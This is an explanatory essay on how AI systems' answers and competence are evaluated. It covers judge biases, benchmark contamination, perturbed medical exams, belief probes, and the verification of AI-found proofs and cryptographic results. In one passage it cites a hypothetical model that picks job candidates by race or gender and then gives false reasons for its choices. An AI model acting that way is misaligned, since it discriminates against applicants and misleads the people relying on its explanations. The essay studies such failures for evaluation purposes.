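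A long review can make more work for the paper's author than for the person judging the review. Li describes an AI review with more than 30 bullet points, each of which the author would normally have to answer. Authors at AAAI-26 named nitpicking, verbosity and weak judgment of the big picture as the AI reviews' main faults. An editor comparing two reports side by side doesn't have to reply to them, and so may take the longer one to be more careful.

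A preference for polished work is harder to classify as a bias, because layout is part of the job in a sales presentation, while a judge impressed by the layout of a safety report may miss a wrong figure. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 won 14 percent of comparisons when the work was plain text, but 45 to 48 percent when it was a PDF, spreadsheet or slide presentation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Different occupations use different kinds of file, so appearance may explain only part of this gap. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its layout and facts.

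Style can also reveal which work an AI produced. GDPval removed model names from the file names but did not edit the text. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who recognises a model is no longer blind to the source, and may score it lower out of dislike or higher out of admiration. King and Worthington tested the effect of style by rewriting the human reports in the AI's style, and Turner says the AI reports still won.

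Graders also lack the time to find some errors. A grader who spends one hour on work that took seven can't repeat every calculation. Suppose 30 percent of a system's reports and 10 percent of a professional's contain a serious hidden error, and graders find a third of these errors. They will then find errors in 10 percent of the system's reports and about 3 percent of the professional's, so a real difference of 20 percentage points will look like 7. In most of the faulty reports, graders will miss the error and compare only surface qualities.

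Researchers can measure this weakness by planting known errors in some of the answers and counting how many the judges catch. If the judges miss most of them, a win rate from the same judges is mainly evidence of how well the answers are presented.

### When the judge is an AI model

AI judges cost much less than experts and can read every pair of answers twice. Researchers usually check whether they are good enough by comparing their verdicts with those of experts. On GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human graders 66 percent of the time, while human graders agreed with one another 71 percent of the time.

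These figures sound close, but both leave room for many mistakes. Suppose that one piece in every pair is better, that ties don't occur, and that graders make mistakes independently. If each expert picks the better piece with probability *q*, two experts agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

This equals 0.71 when *q* is about 0.82. An automated grader that agrees with such experts 66 percent of the time would be correct about 75 percent of the time.

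Mistakes of this kind favour the worse side because they pull its win rate up toward 50 percent, the rate either side would get from a judge that couldn't tell good work from bad. If a model's work is better than the professional's in only 30 percent of pairs, these experts would give it a win rate of about 37 percent, and the automated grader would give it about 40 percent.

The main judge in *Joules-to-GDP*, a small Gemini model, agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72 percent. Three AI judges from different companies agreed with one another on 72 to 77 percent of comparisons. The sample of expert judgments is too small to show whether the AI judges agreed more with one another than with the experts.

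An AI judge can agree closely with experts and still have a systematic preference. King and Worthington cite research in which AI models tended to prefer text written by other AI models. They chose a judge from a different company so that it would not favour its own developer's work, but such a judge could still prefer AI-written text in general or make the same mistakes as the model it judges. Li cites work by Baumann and colleagues that criticises AI judging on these grounds.

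Shared mistakes matter most when one model is used to check another. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of the same yes-or-no questions correctly, and researchers accept only the answers on which both agree. The value of this check depends on how often the second model is wrong on the questions the first gets wrong.

| Share of the first model's errors that the second also makes | Answers on which they agree | Agreed answers that are right |
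|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% |

If two AI models make independent errors, their agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 80 to 94 percent. Models that share all their errors agree most often, but their agreement doesn't make the answer any more likely to be right. A high agreement rate therefore can't by itself show that either model is reliable.

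In open-ended work, an AI judge may also share the misconceptions of the AI it is judging. If Claude wrongly criticises a sound statistical method because many textbooks warn against it, GPT-5.5 may have learned the same warning and count the criticism as a strength. Dolan reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026) that King and Worthington also ran their comparison with the full paper given to the judge, and the AI report still won at least 132 of 134 pairs. That answers the objection that the judge hadn't seen the paper, but a judge with the same misconception as the reviewer would still approve the criticism after reading the paper.

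The editors' verdicts are few but valuable, because people are less likely than another model to share a model's particular mistakes. The editors preferred the AI reports in 26 of their 30 choices, so it is unlikely that GPT-5.5 preferred those reports only because they came from an AI. But the editors and GPT-5.5 may both have liked reports that sounded thorough.

### Experts judge one another too

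Defenders of AI judges can reply that science has always relied on judges who share a background with the people they judge. Researchers review one another's papers and professors mark their colleagues' students, and all of them learned from much the same books. If this shared background doesn't discredit human peer review, it seems unfair to count it against AI judges.

The reply is right that human judges are also inconsistent and have superficial preferences. Professionals on GDPval disagreed with one another in 29 percent of comparisons, and the people who rated reviews at the machine-learning conference disagreed about as often and preferred padded reviews. An AI judge with the same faults to the same degree is no worse than the judges it replaces, and researchers can correct some of its faults more easily, for example by reversing the order of every pair.

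Evidence from paper reviewing suggests that three AI judges provide fewer than three independent opinions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the overlap between the points that different AI reviewers raised was 21 percent, compared with 3 percent between human reviewers, so a second human reviewer usually adds more new points than a second AI reviewer does. This doesn't prove that the AI reviewers share more errors, since two reviewers who both find a paper's worst flaw will also overlap.

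A human referee with a mistaken view of statistics affects only the few papers she reads in a year. If many journals used a model with the same mistaken view, they would all reject the same sound papers, and an author who tried another journal would get the same verdict.

Human judgments can also be checked against later events, such as a failed replication or a client's lawsuit over a contract. Researchers can test AI judges in a similar way. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, tracks which papers three leading finance journals published within two years of a conference. This avoids asking one model to judge another's report, though a journal's decision is still an expert opinion and doesn't prove a paper's quality.

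Even that standard may not stay independent of AI for long. The same study cites an analysis of reviews at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, in which a detection program classified about 21 percent as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. Such programs make mistakes, but if the figures are roughly right, comparing AI reviews with "human" reviews from that conference would partly mean comparing AI with AI. King and Worthington had less of this problem because many of their human reports were written before ChatGPT was released.

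## Do correct answers come from competence or from something else?

A system can pass an exam, match a panel of experts or win a blind comparison without having the ability that its result suggests. It may have guessed, or seen the questions in training. The answer options may have revealed the right one, or a medical case may have contained a stock phrase that usually goes with one diagnosis. Such answers are correct but not apt, in Sosa's sense.

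These explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the test.

| If the score came from | Researchers can | And the system will probably |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Ask fresh questions | Get fewer right |
| Cues in the options | Hide the options | Get fewer right |
| Stock phrasing | Change a fact that should change the answer | Give the old answer |
| Stock phrasing | Change wording that should not matter | Change its answer |
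| Luck | Repeat the questions | Give varying answers |

The two tests for stock phrasing fit the definition of competence in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023). A model is competent at a task if its answers depend only on the features of a question that determine the right answer, and not on features that only tend to occur alongside it. In English, for example, the choice between "crosses" and "cross" depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, and inserting a phrase after the subject makes no difference. Similarly, a system's diagnosis of the patient with Addison's disease should change if her blood results point to a different disease, and stay the same if she is a librarian instead of a teacher.

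### Questions from the training data

The surest test for contamination uses questions written after a model's training ended. Forecasting tournaments do this automatically, since nobody yet knows the outcomes. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes MedEvalArena, a medical benchmark that researchers can regenerate with new questions. But a lower score on new questions doesn't prove contamination, because those questions may be harder. Questions written by AI models may also favour topics that models know well.

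Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, looked for contamination in old questions instead. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on publicly available medical exam questions. They gave each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. If a model is given four drug names and describes the same patient as the original question, that question was probably in its training data.

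The strongest models reconstructed one question in four, but they were about as accurate on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so contamination probably explains little of their scores. Suppose a model can reconstruct a quarter of the questions, and it answers 96 percent of those and 92 percent of the rest correctly. Even if contamination explains the whole difference, it has raised the model's overall score only from 92 to 93 percent.

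This method can miss leaks, since recognising a question is easier than reciting it. Many people who couldn't write out a song's lyrics would notice a wrong word. It can also raise false alarms, because four unusual options may be enough for a model to work out the question.

### Hiding the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked the questions without the answer options. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each free-text answer matched the answer key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent.

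Random guessing explains only a small part of this fall. A model that knows 76 percent of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 82 percent, so hiding the options would lower its score by six points, not 31. Recognition probably explains more. A candidate who couldn't name Addison's disease unprompted may still pick it from a list after ruling out the alternatives. Some questions also depend on the list. "Which of these is a risk factor for stroke?" has many right answers without the options, but the answer key contains only one.

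The drop in scores without answer options suggests that 82 percent overstates how often these models would name the right diagnosis for a real patient, when there is no list of four to choose from. It doesn't show that the models know less than doctors. Physicians would presumably lose points for the same reasons as the models, but Nananukul and Kejriwal did not test any without options.

Scores fell the most for the two models with specialised medical training, both versions of Google's MedGemma, when the answer options were removed. With the options, the smaller version had outscored three of the five small models from other companies. A hospital that chose a model by its multiple-choice score might therefore pick one that depends unusually heavily on the options.

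### Changing the facts

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models rely on seeing a familiar answer. They took questions from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of the questions. All six models did worse on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93 to 84 percent, o3-mini's from 96 to 79, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81 to 43.

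Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, since the medicine hasn't changed. But the altered task is harder. A doctor who is fairly sure a patient only needs reassurance will choose that option if she sees it. If it is missing, she has to be confident that none of the listed treatments is acceptable. Physicians might also have lost points on the altered version, but the study had no human comparison.

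The two models whose scores fell least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the ones trained to reason at length before answering. Newer models might do better still. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports scores of 92 to 99 percent for four models on the unaltered MedQA, but those scores don't measure how well the models would do on the altered version.

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same 100 questions, which they wrote so that a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which medical texts often mention together with bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain and so can't have a brain bleed. About half of the questions included an option to seek more information, because acting on a reflex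 is sometimes worse than waiting.

Five physicians averaged 66 percent on these questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 percent, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48. Asked about an unreliable blood pressure reading, o1 recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

The physicians' lead is less certain than it looks. Their average had a standard error of 5.3 points. If that reflects differences between the five physicians, the 95 percent confidence interval for physicians in general runs from about 51 to 81 percent, which just includes DeepSeek-R1's score. Kim and colleagues designed the questions to exploit models' weaknesses, and the result might reverse if the questions targeted physicians' weaknesses instead. The physicians didn't answer ordinary versions of the questions, so nobody can tell how much the twists lowered their scores. The models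 date from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

People fall for familiar patterns too. Kim and colleagues call the fault the *Einstellung* effect, psychologists' term for sticking to a habitual solution when a problem needs a different one. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) reports that most of the hardest fifth of a set of medical exam questions need only ordinary knowledge, but the most striking detail in the case is not the one that matters. About a fifth of these hard questions are difficult because the fact is obscure. A model misled by an alarming but irrelevant detail is therefore making a mistake that exam writers expect from people.

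Researchers also alter details that shouldn't affect the answer. *EXCISE* (2026) adds irrelevant sentences that use medical words, such as one saying that a patient's zodiac sign is Cancer. Other changes are meant to mislead. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes a program that inserts sentences that steer the reader toward a wrong option, and another that changes one of the patient's measurements to an impossible value. A competent physician would ignore the misleading sentences but question the impossible measurement.

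Translating a question shouldn't change its answer either. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* gives results for the medical questions of MMLU, a broad exam, in several languages. The model Clef-flash got 99 percent right on the standard version and 79 percent in Yoruba, a West African language. Another model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, fell only from 98 to 91 percent. Faulty translations could explain some of the loss, but not why one model lost about three times as much as the other. A doctor who doesn't speak Yoruba would do worse than either model, but she would know that she hadn't understood the question.

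### Asking again

Repeating a question helps rule out lucky guesses. Kim and colleagues put each question to each model 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days so that the model would not see exactly the same text. They counted a model as confidently correct on a question if it was right at least 11 times. A model that picked at random from five options would be right that often on only about one question in 80,000.

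Asking the same question repeatedly can't rule out memory, stock phrases or cues in the answer options as the source of a correct answer, because each of these will usually produce the same answer every time. Repeated runs are therefore most informative when researchers also change the facts of the case.

### Checking the steps

In all of these tests, researchers infer how a system reached its answer from whether the answer was right. When an AI agent searches the web and writes down its reasoning, researchers can examine the steps directly. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark for doing this. Three experts labelled more than 1,800 steps from 190 searches. An AI model whose labels agreed well with the experts' then scored a further 28,493 searches.

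SeekBench scores the agent's evidence at each turn, giving one point if it is clear and one if it is sufficient to answer the question. Evidence is good with two points, partial with one, and poor with none. SeekBench uses these labels to measure three abilities.

- **Groundedness** is the share of the agent's reasoning steps whose factual content has support in the evidence it has found.
- **Recovery** is the share of searches in which the agent has reached good evidence or a correct answer by a given turn.
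- **Calibration error** measures how often the agent makes the wrong decision about whether to answer. It should answer when its evidence is good and keep searching when it isn't.

Suppose an agent's evidence is poor on 50 percent of turns, partial on 30 percent and good on 20 percent. It answers on 10 percent of the poor turns, 20 percent of the partial ones and 70 percent of the good ones. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.17, so it makes the wrong decision on 17 percent of turns.

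Shao and colleagues compared a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with the same model given a few worked examples and with search agents that developers had trained by rewarding success.

| Agent | Searches where it answered without ever having good evidence | Searches where it had good evidence but did not answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63% | 3% | 0.33 |
| With worked examples | 51% | 2% | 0.32 |
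| Trained to search | 35% | 9% | 0.31 |

The trained agents answered without good evidence much less often, but their reasoning was no better grounded. The model with worked examples had the highest groundedness, but evidence supported only 27 percent of its reasoning steps. Checking only the final answers would not have revealed this. Agents recovered fastest from poor evidence by refining their search terms or following up on what they had found, while repeating a similar search hardly helped.

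The trained agents were right in 31.6 percent of the answers they gave with good evidence and 8.4 percent of those they gave without any. Correct answers without evidence may have come from luck or the model's memory, so they do not show that the agents are skilled at searching.

SeekBench's scores can also mislead. Planning steps scored below 20 percent for groundedness, perhaps partly because a plan to search for a patient's medication, for example, isn't a claim that needs evidence. The recovery score counts a correct answer even if the agent never found good evidence, so a lucky guess can count as a successful search. An agent that already knows an answer loses marks for giving it without looking it up, although memory is a competence too. The agents tested are small models from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the method works for any agent that shows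 its steps.

### When a model believes what it says

The reason a model gives for an answer may not be the real one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine a model that recommends job candidates based on race or gender and then justifies its choices on other grounds. They propose looking at the numbers inside a model as it processes a sentence to find out what it believes. Researchers do this with a probe, a separate program that uses only those numbers to estimate whether the model treats the sentence as true.

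Human beliefs are easier to test in one respect, because people care about money. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. We can't learn what a language model believes by offering it the same bet, because it can't collect the winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling something inside a model belief-like.

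- **Accuracy:** What the probe reads is mostly true on settled questions that the model ought to get right.
- **Coherence:** The readings are logically consistent and survive rewording. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it disbelieves that Paris is not in France.
- **Uniformity:** The same method of reading works across subjects, from cities to medicine.
- **Use:** The model relies on the representation in deciding what to write.

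Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it. If they alter the model's internal state so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and the model then advises someone to go out in the rain with a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the representation was probably guiding its advice.

Accuracy alone isn't enough to show competence. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe, built by other researchers, that had separated true sentences from false ones with over 80 percent accuracy on sentences without negations. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60 percent, even after the probe had trained on other negated sentences. The probe had apparently learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as resemblance to statements that are easy to verify online. Another team found that a model's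 internal marker of truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against a uniform representation of truth.

Other definitions are stricter. One of those that Fierro and colleagues adapt to language models requires a system to believe everything that follows from its beliefs. By that standard people have few beliefs, because nobody works out all the consequences of what they think. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions are more useful because a system can meet them to different degrees, and experiments can test how far it does.

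A model that gives advice must also keep track of what its user believes. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a test of 24 models on 13,000 questions. In some questions, a user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks whether they believe it. The right answer is yes even if the claim is false. The newer models told true claims from false ones about 91 percent of the time. But Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that these models acknowledged only 62.6 percent of users' false beliefs, compared with 95 percent of false beliefs attributed to someone else.

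The gap suggests that the models can represent a false belief but start correcting it when it belongs to the user. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, tested this explanation on ten open-weight models. The models acknowledged 25 percent of false beliefs when they checked in their written reasoning whether the claim was true, and 76 percent when they didn't. For phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 48 to 81 percent, while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37 percent.

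A single instruction largely removed the failure, so most of it was due to performance rather than competence. The failure could still matter to a psychiatrist, who needs an accurate record of what a patient with delusions believes and may not know that the instruction is necessary. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models.

### The fault lines argument

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that even complete agreement with human answers would not show that a language model exercises judgement. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from perceiving a situation to weighing it against one's values, and claim that language models do something fundamentally different at each. People draw on experience, reason about causes and notice when they may be wrong, whereas a language model,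 in their view, only continues text in a statistically likely way. Its answers are true when likely text happens to match the facts, or when something outside the model, such as a search engine, constrains it.

"Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence" uses the term "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating evidence, so people feel they know something without doing the work of judging it. The paper argues that more accurate models don't solve this problem and may make it worse, because people will see even less reason to check.

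Reliabilists would say that results matter more than inner workings. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman did much to develop, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A standard example is the chicken sexer, who can sort newly hatched chicks by sex very accurately but may be unable to explain how. If she succeeds with different breeds, in different lights and on different days, it would be odd to deny that she is competent. By the same reasoning, a system that keeps diagnosing correctly when researchers change the wording, hide the answer options and alter the facts is competent at diagnosis, even if its methods are nothing like a doctor's.

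The reliabilists have the better case on competence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues infer too much from how models learn. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a system trained only to predict text may still track the truth because doing so helps it predict, just as evolution selected for reproduction but produced animals that get many things right. They also cite work that decoded the state of the board from inside a model playing Othello, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models track only patterns in text.

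The claim that language models can't withhold judgement is also too strong. GPT-5-thinking-mini made far fewer mistakes than an older model on OpenAI's factual test because it abstained so often. Even if "I don't know" is just more text, it does much of what error-monitoring does for a person when a model writes it mainly where it would otherwise have been wrong.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a stronger argument about conditions that nobody has tested. A record of success covers only the situations in which someone collected it. If we know that a doctor reasons from the causes of a disease, we have some reason to expect her to cope with a case unlike any she has seen. We have much less reason to expect this of a system if we know only that it has scored well so far. They are also right that agreement with people is a poor test if the people may be wrong. Some jobs also require more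 than correct answers. A judge has to give reasons that the losing side can challenge, and someone has to answer for the verdict. A reliable system that can't do this may be competent to advise but unfit to decide the case.

### The generality problem

Reliabilism has its own well-known difficulty, the generality problem, which the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in a 1998 article. The process that produces any particular belief belongs to many types at once, and these types may have very different success rates.

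Suppose a patient describes her symptoms in Yoruba and Clef-flash diagnoses a rare disease. The system answered 99 percent of MMLU's medical questions correctly in the standard version and 79 percent in Yoruba. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* also reports scores of 92 percent on MedQA and 63 percent on MedXpertQA, two other sets of medical questions. The diagnosis answers a medical question, is in Yoruba and concerns a rare disease, so none of these figures can simply be taken as the system's reliability for this patient.

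A very broad class mixes easy questions with hard ones. A very narrow class, such as this patient's question alone, has a success rate of either 0 or 100 percent, and we can't tell which until we know the answer. Narrow classes also provide less data. If a system gets 80 percent right, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about two points either way on 1,273 questions, but about 16 points on 25 questions about rare diseases in Yoruba. The sensible choice is usually the narrowest class that matches the case on the features known to matter and still contains enough questions.

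Researchers also have to choose the class of questions without looking at who answered them correctly. Kim and colleagues selected the 20 questions that most of their physicians had missed, on which the physicians averaged 36 percent and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51 percent. This doesn't show that the model is better than physicians at hard questions, because the physicians' own answers determined which questions were selected, as the specialists' answers did for GPQA Diamond. The overall scores imply that DeepSeek-R1 got about 52 percent of the other 80 questions right, so its accuracy was about the same on the questions physicians found hard as on the rest.

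Philosophers have not found a general solution to this problem, but a hospital can deal with it by specifying the class of patients it cares about. Suppose a system correctly diagnoses 95 percent of patients with typical symptoms and 50 percent of those with misleading ones. It will correctly diagnose about 94 percent of patients in a clinic where 2 percent have misleading symptoms, but only 77 percent in a referral hospital where 40 percent do.

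## How can a system be checked when it knows more than the experts?

To tell whether a system has diagnosed a patient correctly, someone has to know the right diagnosis. If the system is more accurate than the people who judge it, a test that relies on their opinions cannot show that it is.

Suppose a panel of doctors answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, and researchers use its answers as the key. A system that is right on all 100 scores 90, because the key marks it wrong on the ten questions the panel missed. A system that repeats the panel's ten mistakes and adds ten of its own also scores 90, although it is right only 80 percent of the time. A system can score 100 only by giving the same answer as the panel on every question, including the ten the panel got wrong, so no result on this test could show that a system is better than the panel.

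Experts can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found, so they can check some systems that know more than they do. Radiologists who had missed a fracture usually agreed it was there once a colleague pointed it out, and models have helped auditors find wrong answers in exam keys. But this works only if the experts look again and can follow the explanation. When they can't follow it, researchers need a way to check answers that doesn't depend on expert opinion.

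### The First Proof trial

Mathematicians ran into this problem when they tried to grade AI systems in a project called First Proof. They gave four systems ten questions from their own research, which they had solved but not yet published. Husain's *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* identifies the entrants as OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and systems from academic groups at UCLA, Princeton and ETH Zurich. Specialists refereed the answers blind. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* lists the four possible ratings, which resemble a journal's: essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected.

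The results came out on 10 June 2026. Nature reported that the systems fell short of the best human mathematicians. The top system got six or seven of the ten questions basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

However, no human sat the test. Each question was included because a mathematician had already solved it, so a human score of ten out of ten was guaranteed. Specialists outside their own fields might have scored much lower than six. Husain also notes that Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos were absent because the organisers couldn't rule out human help.

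On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, as Quanta Magazine reported. They proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". In October, OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain problems are for computers. In 2022, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow had written that AI was a long way from being able to fill in the details of his proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine that AI would find the proofs itself within five years. P versus NP, the most famous question in his field, is still open.

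These successes can't be compared with First Proof's success rate, because OpenAI chose which results to announce. They also make refereeing harder. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, First Proof's organisers had already found that some AI solutions in an earlier batch were nearly impossible to vet.

### What a proof checker checks

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. Lean rejects the proof unless every step follows from accepted axioms and earlier results.

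Lean checks a proof in the same way regardless of who wrote it or how they found it. A diagnosis that is right by luck gives little reason to trust the next one, but a valid proof that an AI system found by luck is as good as one it found through skill, so accepting it doesn't require trusting the system's competence.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 if both are natural numbers, since no natural number is negative. Someone who forgets this can write a formula that looks right, prove it, and end up with a true theorem about something else. People still have to compare the formal statement with the mathematical claim, and check which axioms the proof assumes.

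The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows what such a check involves. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With *n* variables there are 2^*n* settings to try. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but the hypothesis was that the time they need must still grow exponentially with *n*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the precise version, which is that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT requires time 2^(*cn*).

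OpenAI's algorithm takes time of roughly

2^(*n* × log log *n* / √log *n*),

leaving out constants and less important factors. The hypothesis is false if the number multiplying *n* in the exponent shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. With logarithms to base 2, the multiplier is about 0.13 when *n* is 2^10,000 and about 0.02 when *n* is 2^1,000,000, and it keeps falling.

Lean checked a slightly different theorem. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that this theorem's bound has the square of log log *n*. The multipliers for the same two values of *n* are then about 1.8 and 0.40. This bound is weaker, but its multiplier also falls toward zero, so the Lean proof refutes the hypothesis without confirming the paper's faster running time.

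According to Popular AI, human reviewers had to establish that the formal version of 3-SAT matches the ordinary one, and that the definitions of the machine and its running time express the intended limit. If the definition of running time had left out some of the machine's work, the theorem could have been true without applying to real computers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the formal statement the day after the announcement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound.

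Szeider also calculated how large an input must be before the algorithm saves any work. On inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, it tries every setting. No computer could store a larger input, so the result has no direct practical use. Checking the proof in Lean could not have corrected a reader who took "faster algorithm" to mean faster software, because the theorem is not about software speed.

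Checking a statement is much less work than checking a proof. For an earlier release of ten results by OpenAI, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. But writing a formal proof can be laborious even when the mathematics is easy. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of a step in a well-known proof, the claim that a computer can carry out some simple operations on strings of bits in a reasonable time. He had left this step out of his own account of the proof because it is so obvious, yet it is very complicated to formalise. AI is also making formal proofs easier to write. While Fortnow was drafting the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result that he had used to illustrate the difficulty.

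A proof can also be certain without anyone understanding it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999, to organise groups to study them. The Chinese newspaper article *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo called the first version he received completely unreadable, and that the group rewrote it before publication. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm its model found with no human input. Its page rates human understanding of the paper as "some parts".

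Mathematicians can come to understand a new result quickly. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another a month later. Mathematicians want such proofs because checking a theorem establishes only that it is true, and they need to know why it is true to use the idea elsewhere.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Some answers need no formal proof because anyone can test them directly. For example, finding a setting of the variables that solves a 3-SAT puzzle may take a very long search, but checking it only requires going through the list of conditions.

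In October 2026, an AI system found an answer of this kind to a question about the history of cryptography. Websites and software prove their identity with digital signatures, many of which rely on equations called elliptic curves. NIST adopted a standard set of curves in 2000. Each came from a long "seed" number that the National Security Agency had supplied without explanation, and some people suspected the agency had picked seeds that gave it a secret way in.

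Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best explanation people had for where the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves came from. Jerry Solinas, who worked at the NSA, remembered making them from a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". According to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026), an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal Claude model without mentioning this theory, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on a computer's clock.

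Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote his own program to verify it. Valsorda (2026) explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that the program starts the generator at a given second, tries each run of 20 bytes as a seed and rejects those that don't yield a valid curve. When the generator starts at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the seed of P-256, one of the standard curves.

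This could hardly be a coincidence. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, so trying 10,000 candidates for each second gives about 6 × 10^11 candidates. A seed has 160 bits, so there are about 1.5 × 10^48 possible seeds. The chance that any of the candidates would match a given seed by luck is less than one in 10^36. The method also reproduces the seeds of the other curves.

This answer might have failed a test scored by expert opinion, because the leading account was the joke sentence. Valsorda could accept the answer without trusting Claude, Anthropic or his own earlier beliefs.

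But the match shows only where the seeds came from, so Valsorda gives a further argument to rule out a secret weakness. Under the best-known proposal for how the agency could have planted one, it would have needed about 2^70 seeds to choose from. Even if it could pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves, it had only about 2^30. The method also produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody has found out why the others were not chosen.

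### Catching contradictions

When nobody can check an answer directly, researchers can still check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a system gives an event a 60 percent chance of happening and a 55 percent chance of not happening. The two estimates add up to 115 percent instead of 100, so at least one must be too high by 7.5 percentage points or more, though researchers can't tell from this check which one.

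Someone betting against such a system could make a guaranteed profit. They could charge it 60 cents for a promise to pay $1 if the event happens, and 55 cents for a promise to pay $1 if it doesn't. They would collect $1.15 and pay out $1 either way. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses such guaranteed profits to measure how inconsistent a system's forecasts are.

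In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed such checks for systems that exceed human experts. They found that a chess engine sometimes gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. No human could reliably say which evaluation was right, but at least one had to be wrong. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible for a record. A model acting as a judge granted one defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to his criminal record.

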